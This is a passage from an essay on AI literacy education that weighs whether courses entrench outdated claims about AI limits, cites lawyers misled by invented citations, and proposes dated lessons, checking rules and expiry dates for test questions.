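Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI thought it was less capable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing more about AI went with underrating it. But they mostly measured how much people already knew, so their results can't show how a course affects someone's beliefs. Their result is also mainly about willingness to use AI, and someone can refuse to use a tool they think is extremely powerful.

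Official evidence on training is thin as well. The think tank interface points out that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. The OECD's international survey of teachers found that nearly 40% had received training in AI by 2024. In half of the education systems surveyed, trained teachers were less likely to report a strong need for more training, according to the OECD and European Union. The training may have worked, but if teachers felt they had nothing more to learn, they would be slower to notice when something they had learned stopped being true.

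None of this directly measures entrenchment, which is when a course makes people hold an outdated belief for longer than they otherwise would. To measure it, researchers would have to teach a claim that was true at the time, wait until a new model made it false, and find out how quickly people gave it up. They could randomly assign students to learn the limit as a plain fact, learn it with a date attached, or spend the lesson on something else. If the first group believed the claim much more often than the other two six months later, leaving out the date would have done measurable harm. If both groups that learned the limit believed it equally often, and more often than the third group, adding a date wouldn't be enough to prevent entrenchment.

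The idea that courses entrench outdated beliefs is therefore plausible but untested. Outdated claims are easy to find in current teaching materials. It is much less clear whether students believe them for long, or believe them at all when the chatbots on their phones obviously exceed the stated limits.

### The case for teaching limits

Trusting AI too much has repeatedly gotten lawyers into trouble. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) cites a database of 891 legal decisions that mention problems with generative AI, such as invented court cases. There is no count of lawyers who used AI without trouble, so this doesn't give a failure rate, and the number would rise with use even if AI were getting more accurate. But each case can hurt a client who had no say in how the lawyer did the research.

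Some of these lawyers wrongly believed that AI couldn't invent court cases. After a well-known case in 2023, the firm involved explained that it had failed to believe "a piece of technology could be making up cases out of whole cloth". Its lawyers thought ChatGPT looked up existing cases, much as 45% of Americans think a chatbot looks up answers in a database, so they trusted its answers too much. A lesson on how language models write text would have helped them more than a list of tasks AI is bad at.

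In January 2026 NBC News reported on lawyers who had checked the first few citations in a document, found them accurate and assumed that the rest were too. They knew that AI needed checking, but not how much checking would be enough. Suppose a model invents 5% of its citations at random, and a document has 20. Even if the first three are real, the chance that the other 17 are all real is only 42% (0.95^17).

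Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly, worked on a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2024, and senators reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another AI education bill. Consumers do need such teaching, but a campaign using examples from the summer of 2024 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2026.

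A rule about checking would last longer than a list of limits. If an error has probability p and would cost L, and checking costs c, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c, or p > c / L.

Looking up a citation might take five minutes, while a false one might take a lawyer 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, to deal with. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one citation in 1,200 is false. By the same rule, someone asking for a film recommendation needn't check it. As models improve, the error rate falls and the advice changes without anyone rewriting the course. But the advice is only as accurate as the learner's estimate of the error rate, and people are poor at estimating that from a few answers.

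### Lessons that could keep up with AI

The easiest improvement is to add a date. "In June 2026, the free version of this chatbot failed at this task" will always be true, and students can see from the date that they may need to check whether the chatbot still fails. The introductory chapter of the University of Tartu's *What is artificial intelligence, and how does it work?* comes fairly close to this by presenting AI's technical limits as current ones and then discussing how the technology might develop.

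Schools can also use outdated claims as exercises. A teacher could show pupils AI4K12's old poster and ask them to find out which parts are still true. Pupils would learn about today's AI, and also that confident, expert statements about AI can become outdated within a few years. The misconceptions that pupils correct in the Commission and OECD framework's activities tend to overestimate AI, such as "AI is always correct", so an exercise on claims that underestimate it would add some balance.

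The framework already contains good activities for checking what AI can do. In one, teams decide which steps of a task to give to AI, make the same product with and without it, and then revise that division based on the results. In another, pupils write their own criteria for judging an AI system and compare how it performs for different users. A class that repeated such an exercise every term with the same tasks would build its own record of how AI changes.

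Pupils would also need to learn that repeated failures don't prove AI can't do a task. If 30 pupils each try a task once, a model that succeeds 9% of the time would still fail every attempt about 6% of the time (0.91^30). A single verified success shows that the model can do the task, though not that it can do it reliably. The class should record the model's name and the date, because a school's free account may use a model well behind the most capable ones.

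Such lessons take time, equipment and a teacher who is comfortable with AI, and only about one in three teachers in the survey used AI in 2024. Rowe points out that the framework includes activities that need no AI tools, which makes them much easier for schools to adopt. But a lesson taught without AI can't show pupils that AI has changed. Schools that can't give every pupil access could have one teacher run a few agreed tasks on a current model each term, record the date, and share the results with the other teachers.

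Test makers could give every question about what AI can do an expiry date, after which someone has to confirm the answer or drop the question. They could also report scores on these questions separately from scores on how AI works. Expiry dates are harder to use in tests that are repeated to measure trends, because a question whose right answer has changed no longer measures the same thing. Researchers can still use an old question if they leave it out of the score and record how many people give the outdated answer. Repeating the question over several years would show how quickly people give up the outdated belief.
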